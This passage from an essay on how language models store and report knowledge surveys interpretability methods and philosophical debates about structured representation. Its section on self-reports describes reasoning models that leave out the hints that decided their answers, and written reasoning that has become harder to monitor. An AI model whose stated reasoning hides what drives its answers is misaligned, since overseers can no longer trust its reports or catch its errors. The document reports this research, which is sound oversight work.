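For about half of the relations, the map gave the same answer as the full model for more than 60% of subjects. For others, such as a company's chief executive, it almost always failed, although the full model often answered correctly. The method therefore reveals a regular format for some knowledge and misses much of the rest. It also requires an investigator to name the relation and supply examples, so it can't uncover relations that the investigator doesn't already suspect the model has learned.

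### Dictionaries of features

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers used to find the circles of weekdays, do not need such a list. They learn a dictionary of directions, called features, from a large sample of activations. People or other models then label each feature from the texts that activate it. In 2024 a team at Anthropic built dictionaries of up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the team held that feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge.

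This method is impressive for reading single concepts, but the dictionary had large gaps. Claude could list every borough of London, yet the team found features for only about 60% of them. A dictionary can contain only what its training texts activated, and rare knowledge seldom comes up in those texts. The dictionary also describes the activations that the weights produce for particular texts, not the weights themselves.

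Some problems would remain even with more data. Barez and colleagues report that dictionaries trained on the same activations from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features, though frequent and clear features tend to recur. In poorly tuned dictionaries, 10 to 50% of the entries may never become active. Enlarging a dictionary can split a feature for "bank" into one for investment banks and another for river banks, or into several that merely detect the word.

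Absorption is the most troublesome failure for anyone who wants to look up what a model represents. A feature may seem to represent words that start with "s" but stay inactive on "short", because a more specific feature for "short" has partly replaced it. Someone relying on the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model had failed to recognise the first letter. More fundamentally, different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations about equally well, so the entries in any one of them need not be the units the model computes with. Barez and colleagues recommend intervening on a feature to check whether removing it removes the corresponding concept, whether activating it produces the concept, and whether the intervention affects anything else.

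### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph links features to show how they led to an answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas contributing to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This suggests that the model combined two stored facts, and the graph lets an investigator see which ones.

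To draw such graphs, researchers replace the model's feed-forward networks with a more readable substitute built from sparse features. The graph describes the original model only as well as the substitute matches it. According to Barez and colleagues, an 18-layer model running entirely on the substitute had the same top prediction as the original for only about 50% of the prompts in one test. Researchers can make the two match exactly on a particular prompt by adding correction terms and copying the attention patterns from the original run, so an exact match of this kind isn't evidence that the features explain everything.

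Because the method fixes the attention patterns, a graph can show that information about Texas reached the final position but can't explain why attention moved it there. Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each graph covers a single prompt. The Dallas example is better supported than these limitations might suggest, because the researchers confirmed it by intervening on the original model.

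### Turning a model into a knowledge base

Researchers can also ask a model for facts without examining its internals. Yujia Hu and colleagues did this on a very large scale in 2024 to build GPTKB, a knowledge base extracted from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They started with one subject, the engineer Vannevar Bush, and asked the model for facts as triples, such as (Vannevar Bush, field, electrical engineering). Whenever an answer named a new person, place or thing, they asked about that too. They then merged duplicate names and relations.

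The result has over 100 million triples about more than 2.9 million entities, or roughly 35 per entity. Unlike a list of test questions, it can reveal knowledge that the researchers didn't think to ask about. Anyone can also search, count and correct its rows.

Its accuracy is much less impressive than its size. The team checked a sample of triples against web search results and could confirm only about a third. Most of the others were plausible but unconfirmed, and a smaller share were false. A plausible triple about an obscure person could be a fact the search missed or something the model made up when asked.

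For this reason, a triple in GPTKB records the model's answer to one prompt, and a different wording or starting entity might produce a different answer. Correcting a triple also leaves the model unchanged. Extraction produces an inspectable copy of part of the model's knowledge, but the copy has errors of its own, and the weights remain as hard to inspect as before.

### Bits per parameter

A model's storage capacity can be estimated without finding any particular fact. Researchers generate random facts, so that the model can't guess them from general knowledge, and measure how much training reduces its uncertainty about them. In Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li's experiments of 2024, made-up people had random birth dates drawn from 200 years, 12 months and 28 days. There are 67,200 such dates, so knowing one is worth

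log₂(200 × 12 × 28) ≈ 16 bits

Allen-Zhu and Li found that models could store about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared around 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025, partly by training models on random strings, that GPT-style models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the lower of the two capacity estimates gives

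8 billion × 2 bits = 16 billion bits = 2 gigabytes

That is enough for about a billion random birth dates, not counting the information needed to tell the people apart. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the total is 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. The weights themselves take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

These figures measure how much knowledge a model can store but reveal little about how that knowledge is organised. Two gigabytes could hold a well-indexed table or a long list of sentence endings. The estimate for birth dates depends on how well the model predicts a date after a name, so a model gets full credit for completing "Anna Weber was born on" even if it can't name anyone born on that date.

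Another experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li shows how much the difference matters. They trained models on made-up biographies, taught them to answer questions about some of the people, and tested them on the rest. The models memorised the biographies whether each appeared in one wording or several. Those trained on a single wording answered only around 10% of the test questions correctly, while those trained on several wordings, with the sentences in different orders, answered over 90% correctly.

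### A space of words the model could say

The methods described so far help an investigator more than they help the model. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied inspection from inside the model in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They looked for the part of a model's activations that the model can put into words. The title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that the human brain consists of many specialised processes working outside awareness, and that people become conscious of information when it enters a small shared workspace that the other processes can read.

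To find a comparable space in Claude, the team considered what happens to the final layer if the vector h at some earlier layer changes slightly. For small changes, a matrix called the Jacobian describes the effect. They averaged this matrix over 1,000 texts and over all later positions in each text, which gives a single matrix J for every layer. The readout is

scores = W_U · norm(J h)

where W_U is the model's own output matrix and norm is a rescaling step. The result is a score for each token, which measures how strongly the vector inclines the model, averaged over many contexts, to produce that token now or later. The method is called the Jacobian lens, and it assigns each token in the vocabulary its own direction in the residual stream.

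There are more tokens than dimensions, so these directions can together cover the entire vector space. But only a few of them, typically around 25, are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of vectors that such small combinations can form the J-space, and the limit on active directions keeps it small. Its contents are meaningful only from about a third of the way through the network until shortly before the end, where the readout switches to the next word.

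Between those points, the readout contains words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider". The team swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", leaving the rest of the vector unchanged, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The swaps took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answers themselves, which suggests that they changed the intermediate step rather than simply inserting a new answer.

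The J-space affects what Claude says partly because of how the team defined it, so a better test is whether it has more effect than the rest of the vector. The researchers obtained concept vectors by other means, split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped one part at a time. In one experiment, Claude had to name an item it had just thought of, and a swap succeeded if the new item was among its five most likely answers. In the other, Claude had to answer a question with a hidden step, and a swap succeeded only if the new answer was the most likely one.

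| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Hidden step |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept's vector inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the vector | 5% | 28% |

The part of the vectors inside the J-space accounted for only 6 to 7% of their variance in the first experiment and about 10 to 15% in the second. When the team also stopped the remainder from influencing the J-space in later layers, the remainder's success rate on hidden steps fell from 28% to 6%.

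Different processes in a language model can use the same representation, much as different programs can read the same cell of a table. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an example in which researchers replaced "France" with "China" in Claude's J-space and asked four questions. Claude gave China's capital, language, continent and currency, so four different processes had used the swapped representation. The full results were less clear-cut. Over 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps produced the predicted answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers, perhaps because Claude doesn't represent small numbers by the directions of their tokens.

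### What lies outside the space

The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance in Claude's activations at every layer. Variance measures the size of the differences between vectors, so this figure doesn't show how many computations use the space.

Interventions give a better idea of which information the network uses for which task. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for that of "French". Claude then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The network evidently had information about the language that the swap did not change.

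The result was similar for line lengths. When Claude continued a text, it started new lines at about the right column, although no numbers appeared in the J-space. When Claude was asked how many characters a line contained, numbers appeared there, and changing them changed the count it reported. The same information can therefore guide one activity without being available for report, and become available when the model is asked about it.

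The team then removed the ten most active lens directions at every position. With the strongest version of this intervention, accuracy on two-step questions dropped to near zero, while Claude could still classify sentiment, find answers in a passage and do multiple-choice tests of knowledge. Performance on open trivia questions also fell sharply, so the division isn't simply between knowledge and reasoning. Recognising a correct answer apparently depends less on the J-space than producing one does. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less if Claude could write out its steps.

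Outside checks support the main findings. Nanda reports that he and two junior researchers replicated them on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested a Qwen model and two looped models, Ouro and Huginn, which pass their vectors through the same layers several times. Removing the direction for the concept a question was about changed the answer in 28% of cases for Qwen, 29% for Ouro and 39% for Huginn, while removing the direction for an unrelated word never did. The looped models could rebuild a single deleted direction in the next pass, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the concept was irrelevant.

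The lens produces only a list of single tokens, which is an important limitation for reading structured information. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that eight is the number of legs a spider has, and "prompt injection" appears as two unrelated entries. Gurnee and colleagues think the model may well bind concepts together in ways that the lens can't detect. Nanda considers the lens a good way to find the variables in a computation, though this doesn't explain how the model computes them. He also expects it to miss some concepts and produce false alarms.

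The comparison with the human brain is more contentious. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the neuronal version of workspace theory, call the finding a landmark but note that activity in the brain's workspace sustains itself through feedback loops. A transformer has no such loops within a single pass. The experiments on reuse and report don't depend on whether the comparison holds.

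### What models report about themselves

A model may be able to report a fact, how sure it is of that fact, or how it reached an answer, but it isn't equally good at all three.

Models' reports of their confidence can be fairly accurate. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. When a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 70% are correct. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question. This worked well on familiar kinds of question, but the probabilities were less reliable on new kinds. Later training can make calibration worse, as OpenAI reported for GPT-4 in 2023.

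A study of Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests how a model might detect the limits of its knowledge. Lindsey and colleagues found features that make the model more likely to decline to answer, and others, active for well-known names, that suppress the first group. The model normally replied that it didn't know what sport Michael Batkin, a made-up person, played. When the researchers activated the features for known names, it claimed that he played chess. The known-name features therefore affect whether the model answers, but they seem to respond to how familiar a name is. The model can thus answer a question about a familiar name even if it doesn't know the fact in question.

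Claude's reports about the contents of its J-space also depend causally on those contents. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have placed a thought in its activations and asked what it was. When they added the direction for "lightning" while Claude was reading the question, it named lightning. It identified the added concept in 54% of such trials. Switching off the attention heads that spread J-space contents between positions lowered the rate to 9%, while switching off random heads did not lower it. Claude can therefore report something about its own state that isn't in the text.

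Models are much worse at explaining their own methods. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding the units and carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school. It actually used parallel paths, one estimating the size of the sum and another finding its last digit. Dehaene and Naccache cite this mismatch and point out that people have the same problem. In experiments on choice blindness, people readily explain a choice they didn't make. Claude's explanation probably comes from what it has learned about how people add.

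A model may also leave something it has represented out of its reply. In a safety test, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded one of its research teams. Its reply didn't mention the results. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at a position inside them, which suggests that Claude had taken them for an attempt to manipulate it. Someone reading only the reply could have concluded that Claude had overlooked the results. This case impressed Nanda, but he recommends using the lens to suggest explanations and then testing them with other methods.

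The lens is still useful for reasoning models because the steps they write out can omit what decided the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

Newer models don't necessarily improve on this. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that written reasoning had become less monitorable in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that it is harder for people or programs reading the steps to tell what the model is doing. Nanda had argued that as models manage more steps within a single pass, tools for reading their activations would become more important as a backup. These tools require access to the activations, so outsiders who study Astra still depend largely on what it writes.

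## Whether knowledge held in weights counts as structured

Researchers can locate some of a model's knowledge, change it and get the model to report it. Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about whether knowledge held in weights is structured, partly because they use "structured" for different properties, four of which matter here.

- Identifiable parts: particular pieces of the stored material stand for particular things, properties or relations.
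- Systematic recombination: the same parts can form new combinations. A system that can represent "the cat is on the mat" can also represent "the mat is on the cat".
- Change one at a time: someone can alter one item without disturbing unrelated ones.
- Effects that follow content: the system uses an item in a way that fits its meaning, so changing the item also changes whatever follows from it.

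### A database, a map, an archive and a lookup table

A database can meet all four criteria. Suppose one table pairs the Space Needle with Seattle and another pairs each city with its state. If an administrator moves the Space Needle to Portland in the first table, a query for its state returns Oregon. But this depends on good design. If the first table also has a state column, the same change leaves the Space Needle's state listed as Washington.

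A map has identifiable parts, such as the dot for each town, and swapping two dots shows each town in the other's place. A map of 100 towns fixes 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 distances with only 200 coordinates. Moving one town changes its distances to the other 99 and keeps them all consistent, so nobody can change just one distance. It would be odd to call a map unstructured for that reason, so the requirement that structured knowledge can be changed one piece at a time has to apply to the positions of towns rather than to every fact a reader can work out from them.

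The same information can be structured in one form and unstructured in another. An encyclopedia in a compressed archive contains the same information as the printed volumes, but compression programs save space partly by replacing a repeated string with an instruction to copy it from earlier in the text. Suppose "Paris" first appears as the capital of France, and later mentions of the Trojan prince Paris copy those letters. Overwriting the first occurrence with "Lyons" then changes the capital and also renames the prince, because the two unrelated names are spelled the same. After unpacking the archive, a reader can find and correct single statements.

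A giant lookup table pairs every question with an answer. Its entries are easy to find and change, but they are not connected to one another. If someone changes the answer to "In which city is the Space Needle?", the table still gives the old answer to "In which state is the Space Needle?".

| | Identifiable parts | Recombination | Change one at a time | Effects follow content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
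| Database | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if well designed |
| Map | Yes | Yes, for spatial relations | Yes, for places | Yes |
| Compressed archive | No | No | No | No |
| Lookup table | Yes, whole entries | No | Yes | No |

A system can meet some criteria and fail others, and each classic argument against neural networks relies mainly on one or two criteria.

### Systematicity

The best-known of these arguments is about recombination and is much older than the transformer. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, criticised connectionism, the project of explaining the mind with networks of simple units joined by weighted connections. Transformers descend from such networks. The argument runs as follows:

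1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The best explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements.
3. Representations in a connectionist network do not have parts of this kind.
4. So the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought, although a network could be the hardware that runs a system of symbols.

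In support of premise 1, Fodor and Pylyshyn compare knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. Someone with a phrase book could learn to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. No native speaker is in that position. They also bet that an animal that can learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle can learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger than the square.

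Premise 3 needs more defence, because a network can have one unit for John and another for Mary. Fodor and Pylyshyn consider a network that represents "John loves Mary" by switching on three features: John-as-subject, loves, and Mary-as-object. Adding "Bill hates Sally" switches on three more. The same six features would also represent "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", so the network's state is the same in both cases. More specific features, such as being the one who loves Mary, could separate the two, but then the number of features grows towards the number of sentences. With 100 names and 50 verbs, one can form 100 × 99 × 50 = 495,000 sentences in which one person does something to another, while a system with reusable parts needs only the 150 words and a rule for combining them.

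Premise 3 was controversial from the start. Chater and Oaksford replied in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990) that connectionists had made many attempts to represent structure in networks, so structure couldn't be what divided the two sides. According to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), many more such models followed, but it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge.

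*Systematicity redux* describes the challenge as a dilemma. A network that can't explain systematic thought is inadequate as a theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought offers no alternative to the older theory. The second possibility is a problem only for someone who wants to replace that theory. It would give a critic who doubts that language models have structured knowledge a reason to withdraw the doubt, since a network that implements a system of symbols has structured representations.

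The reversal curse is a failure to retrieve facts rather than a failure of systematicity. A model that has learned "Pluto's largest moon is Charon" but can't say what Charon orbits may still understand the fact in either order when it reads it. People show the same gap when they know which line of a song comes next but not which came before. Systematic understanding of sentences is therefore compatible with storing facts so that they can be retrieved in only one direction. Evidence that a model can process new combinations of words doesn't establish that its weights hold facts in a form it can recombine.

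### Parts that are recoverable but not visible

Tim van Gelder replied to Fodor and Pylyshyn in 1990 by distinguishing two ways a whole can have parts. In concatenative composition, the parts are physically present in the whole, as the word "Mary" is in the sentence "John loves Mary". Functional composition requires only general and reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and recovering them from it.

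A number code shows the difference. Let John be 1, loves be 2 and Mary be 3, and use these as powers of the first three primes:

"John loves Mary" = 2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2,250

"Mary loves John" = 2³ × 3² × 5¹ = 360

Although no digit of 2,250 stands for John, anyone can recover the sentence by factoring the number, because every whole number greater than 1 has a unique set of prime factors.

In the same year, Paul Smolensky published a method that does something similar with vectors, the tensor product. It binds each filler, here a person, to a role, here being the one who loves or the one who is loved. Take the simplest case with two dimensions:

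John = (1, 0), Mary = (0, 1)

lover = (1, 0), loved = (0, 1)

Adding the two people gives (1, 1) whoever loves whom. Adding the two role vectors as well gives (2, 2) in both cases, so a plain sum can't distinguish the sentences. Smolensky's method instead multiplies each filler, written as a column, by its role, written as a row. This produces a matrix, and the sentence is the sum of the matrices. With semicolons separating the rows, the results are

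"John loves Mary" = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 1]

"Mary loves John" = [0 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 0] = [0 1; 1 0]

The first is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and the second swaps a vector's two entries. Multiplying either matrix by a role vector gives the person who fills that role. The identity turns the lover vector (1, 0) into (1, 0), which is John, while the swap turns it into (0, 1), which is Mary.

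In this example each entry of the matrix still has its own meaning. That is because of the convenient choice of vectors. Suppose instead that

John = (0.8, 0.6), Mary = (−0.6, 0.8)

lover = (0.6, 0.8), loved = (−0.8, 0.6)

"John loves Mary" is now [0.96 0.28; −0.28 0.96]. Both people and both roles contribute to all four numbers, so no part of the matrix stands for John alone. Multiplying the matrix by the lover vector still gives exactly (0.8, 0.6), the vector for John. Information can therefore be spread over every number in a representation and still be fully structured in van Gelder's functional sense.

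The method has two drawbacks. If the sentence becomes "Bill knows that John loves Mary", the whole matrix has to fill the role of the thing known, which takes another multiplication. With ten-dimensional roles, each level of nesting makes the representation ten times larger. And if two unrelated facts are added together, a query for the lover returns a blend of two people unless each fact has its own role.

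Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the parts of a tensor product aren't really there, so they can't cause anything. Researchers became able to test this once they could intervene on activations. If changing only the component for the lover changes the model's answer about the lover and nothing else, that component has a causal role, whether or not it occupies its own set of numbers. Fodor and McLaughlin also argued that a network able to use tensor products need not be systematic, because someone could also build a network that represents "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". This is a fair objection to a theory of why all human thought is systematic, but it matters less for a particular trained model, because researchers can test whether the model handles both sentences.

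In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt ran a test of this kind on models from the Pythia and LLaMA families, using contexts that said where each of two people lived. They found that a model tags the first person and their country with one vector, and the second pair with another. When they swapped the tags, the models answered as though the two people had swapped countries. The model adds vectors, but it keeps a separate sum for each word's position in the text, so it can match a person to a country by their tags. Premise 3 is therefore false of these transformers for small sets of facts in the context, although the experiment doesn't show how their weights store facts learned in training.

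### Knowledge spread over all the weights

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) make an argument about storage in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They start from the everyday view of beliefs, which they say is committed to propositional modularity, the idea that beliefs are separate states that have meanings and cause other beliefs and actions. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau may believe both that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service, either of which would expose the butler's alibi as a lie. When Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying, there is normally a fact about which belief led him to that conclusion.

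Ramsey and colleagues then built a network that, they argue, has no such states. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it on 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false), until its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network holds what it has learned in 68 weights and 5 biases, and many of these numbers contribute to the answer for each statement. The trained network also classified two new statements correctly, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

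Network B had the same design as Network A but also learned that fish have eggs. Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the new statement, whereas a database would have gained one row. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one statement played a causal role in its response to another.

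They conclude that if human memory works like Network A, there are no beliefs as people ordinarily understand them. They don't argue that it does, and they admit that discovering a hidden encoding with a separate state for each statement would seriously undermine their argument. Nobody had good tools for finding such an encoding in 1990.

Comparing two separately trained networks is also a weak test, because differences between them don't show whether Network A has separable states. Two people who both know that dogs have fur have different connections in their brains, and two copies of a database can store the same row at different places on disk. The comparison would be more informative if Network B had started from Network A's final weights and learned only the new statement.

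Research on language models has since found some of the hidden encoding that Ramsey and colleagues considered possible. Swapping Claude 3.5 Haiku's Texas features changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento. That experiment is very close to Clouseau's case because it shows which piece of information led to a conclusion on a particular occasion.

Ramsey and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They point out that a pattern of activation lasts only while the network processes an input, whereas people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. A lasting belief would have to be in the weights. Researchers have changed single facts in the weights of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but such edits can affect other facts and often don't carry through to the consequences of the new fact. The original argument therefore went too far in treating questions about single facts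 as senseless. Its claim about storage has held up better, since no one has shown that a language model keeps each fact in its own lasting state.

### Knowledge in a system and knowledge available to it

Even separable facts might be of limited use to the system that contains them. In 1993 the philosopher Andy Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith distinguished knowledge that is in a system from knowledge that is available to it. In *Learning & Labeling*, a commentary on their paper, Dennett (1993) quotes their view that a mind needs to be something that "enriches itself from within by re-representing the knowledge that it has already represented."

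Karmiloff-Smith called this process representational redescription and based the idea on how children learn. In one of her experiments with Bärbel Inhelder, children had to balance blocks on a narrow bar, and some blocks had a weight hidden in one end. Children of four or five often succeeded by moving a block until it felt right. Children of about six did worse on the weighted blocks. They insisted on placing every block at its middle, and when a weighted one fell off, they said it couldn't be balanced. By eight or nine, children could balance both kinds. The six-year-olds still had the younger children's manual skill, but they had also formed a theory that they could apply deliberately and later correct, though it was wrong for some blocks.

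In another experiment, Karmiloff-Smith asked children to draw a house or a person that doesn't exist. Children aged four to six mostly changed the size or shape of a part, or left one out. Those aged eight to ten were more likely to add parts from other things, such as wings on a house. She concluded that younger children's knowledge of how to draw a house was a fixed routine, whose parts they couldn't yet use elsewhere.

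The argument against networks is that flexible thought requires redescription, in which a system turns its skills into knowledge with parts that other processes can use. Children do this on their own, often after they have mastered a task, but a network changes its weights only to reduce its errors, so nothing drives it to reorganise its knowledge once it performs well. One of James McClelland's models learned to predict which side of a balance scale would go down. In a chapter of *Taking Development Seriously*, edited by Thomas, Mareschal and Knowland, he recalls the criticism that work such as his had dealt with knowledge but had failed to address redescription, which Karmiloff-Smith thought more important.

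The third step is false as a general claim. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small transformers trained on arithmetic could get all their training examples right and, after much further training, suddenly begin to solve new ones. Neel Nanda and colleagues examined such a network in 2023. It first memorised sums, then gradually built a method for adding by rotation while its score on the training examples hardly changed. The training procedure penalised large weights, which favoured the general method because it needed smaller weights than memorisation did. A network can therefore reorganise what it has learned after it has mastered its examples. But this wasn't redescription in the full sense, because nothing in the experiment enabled the network to use the new method for other tasks or to report it.

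Only some of a language model's knowledge is available for different processes to use. In Claude, several processes could use the same representation of a country. By contrast, Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers by one method and described another, so the method it used was in the system but not available to it. Similarly, the representations of grids that several models formed from random walks were inert.

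Carassa and Tirassa (1994) argued in *Representational redescription and cognitive architectures* that redescription concerns how a system uses knowledge rather than how it represents it. The experiments on Claude give this some support, because information already guiding its line breaks became available for it to report when someone asked how long a line was. In children, though, redescription is a lasting change, whereas what a language model works out in one conversation doesn't carry over to the next by itself.

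### Explicit knowledge and traceable inference

Some critics object mainly that people can't check what a network knows. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) argue that language models produce plausible text that isn't always correct and lack some aspects of reasoning. They list 16 things a trustworthy AI should have and recommend a system in which people select explicit pieces of knowledge and an inference engine derives what follows from them. Such a system can show every step of even a long argument, along with the source of each piece of knowledge it used.

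Their example is Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat started in 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge in a formal language. A tiny system of this kind might contain two statements, "Every dog has fur" and "Rex is a dog", each with the name of the person who entered it. If the system concludes that Rex has fur and Rex turns out to belong to a hairless breed, an auditor can trace the mistake to the first statement and correct it. No comparable procedure exists for a language model that has given a wrong answer from its weights.

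Explicit systems usually give up some expressive power for this, since reasoning in a richer logic takes longer. According to Lenat and Marcus, most use something simple and fast, such as a knowledge graph, while Cyc can reason in a much more expressive logic in real time. Outsiders have had little chance to check how well it does so. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) notes that Cyc is closed and proprietary, and suggests that this may be why it got a lukewarm reception elsewhere.

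Traceable reasoning is an advantage, and the written steps of a reasoning model are a poor replacement because they can omit what decided the answer. But a traceable argument can still lead to a false conclusion, as Rex's fur shows, and a result can be checkable even if some of the knowledge used to reach it isn't explicit. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean used knowledge in their weights to find the steps, and the kernel checked each step regardless of where it came from. This works well in mathematics because a proof contains everything needed to check it, but for a claim about a medicine or a court case, someone has to check the source.

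Lenat and Marcus want to combine the two approaches. Their argument also leaves open whether knowledge in weights is structured, because a system could have knowledge that it can separate and recombine even if no outsider can read it.

### Tacit knowledge

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, proposes tacit knowledge, a notion taken from the philosopher Martin Davies, as a category between explicit knowledge and mere behaviour. A system such as Cyc has explicit knowledge of a rule because it stores the rule and consults it. At the other extreme, a system may only conform to a rule. An image classifier that separates cats from dogs may conform to a rule about pointed ears and also to one about slit pupils, and we can't tell from its correct answers which rule it relies on, if either. A system with tacit knowledge of a rule doesn't have to store it as a readable statement,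 but something inside the system must carry out the operation that the rule describes.

Davies set three conditions in 1990:

- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs must be about something. The text that goes in and out of a language model qualifies easily.
- Causal systematicity: when several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, one internal mechanism must be responsible for all of them. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to" should both lead to "Paris" through the same mechanism. A network that memorised each sentence separately would fail.
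- Syntactic structure: inputs with the shared meaning must have some common physical property that activates the mechanism. (Davies's use of "syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar.)

Davies thought that networks with distributed representations would fail the third condition. The pattern of activity for "coffee" differs slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so no single property is present whenever coffee is mentioned. Budding answers that the property doesn't have to be identical each time. A transformer places inputs with similar meanings close together in its vector space, which is enough for the same mechanism to process them.

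The concession in that reply is broader than necessary. In a transformer such as GPT-J, a token has the same embedding in every sentence, so sentences that contain "Eiffel Tower" share an identical property at the input, as Davies required. Budding's weaker condition is needed for descriptions that have no words in common with the name, such as "the iron landmark built for the 1889 World's Fair". The relevant similarity for those descriptions has to arise in the middle layers, because the embeddings of the individual words don't identify the tower.

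For causal systematicity, Budding relies on experiments in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited single facts. If one mechanism produces all the answers about the tower's location, changing it should change all of them and leave answers about other landmarks unchanged. The edits largely did both, though neither perfectly. Budding calls the evidence preliminary and notes that it comes from an early model, GPT-J. She also discusses Peter Hase's finding that edits work about as well in places where tracing doesn't locate the fact, which makes it less certain that the edits changed the original mechanism.

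The result also depends on which pattern one tests, because Davies defined systematicity relative to a pattern. Edited models do well if the pattern consists of rewordings of "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". They do much worse if it includes everything that follows from that sentence, such as which country the tower is in and which river flows nearby. A person who learned that the tower had moved would adjust all of these beliefs. Budding's case is persuasive for the narrow pattern, so it supports tacit knowledge of single facts. It doesn't show that the facts are connected to one another as they are in a well-designed database or on a map.

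### Representations or a lookup table

A sceptic can still suspect that a language model is a kind of lookup table, so large that it seems to understand. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) takes this possibility seriously because a table can reproduce any finite set of inputs and outputs. For Yetman, something between input and output is a representation only if it carries information that the system can exploit and its causal role enables behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances.

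A table returns only what someone has put in it. A multiplication table that ends at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, but a system that represents numbers and has a method for multiplying them can work it out. Yetman therefore looks at cases where the training data can't have contained the answer. One case is a transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Researchers trained it on data that left out a quarter of the tree of possible games, then tested it on games from the whole tree. It still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time.

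In another case, researchers gave a GPT model 60 pairs of colour codes and names from one part of the spectrum and asked it to name colours from another part. Its top three answers included the correct name 34% of the time. The researchers then rotated the whole colour space, so that every code went with a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same. These pairs were very unlikely to have been in the model's training data, yet it scored 36%. When the researchers shuffled the pairs at random, which destroyed the relations, it scored 13%.

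A complete table would also be too large to store. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are about 10⁴³ strings of ten words. Only a small fraction make sense, but even a trillionth of a trillionth of them would be 10¹⁹ entries, far too many for the 16 to 29 billion bits that a model with 8 billion parameters can hold. Such a model has to use the same weights for many inputs.

This leaves a more realistic rival explanation, a large collection of memorised fragments and rules of thumb. Yetman concedes that behaviour alone can't exclude it. He imagines a driver called Maha who reaches her children's school from a place she has never started from. Her arrival suggests that she has a map, but she could have tried every road, or known that taking every second right turn would work. To find out, one has to look for the map and see what happens when one changes it, as researchers do when they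 intervene on a model's activations.

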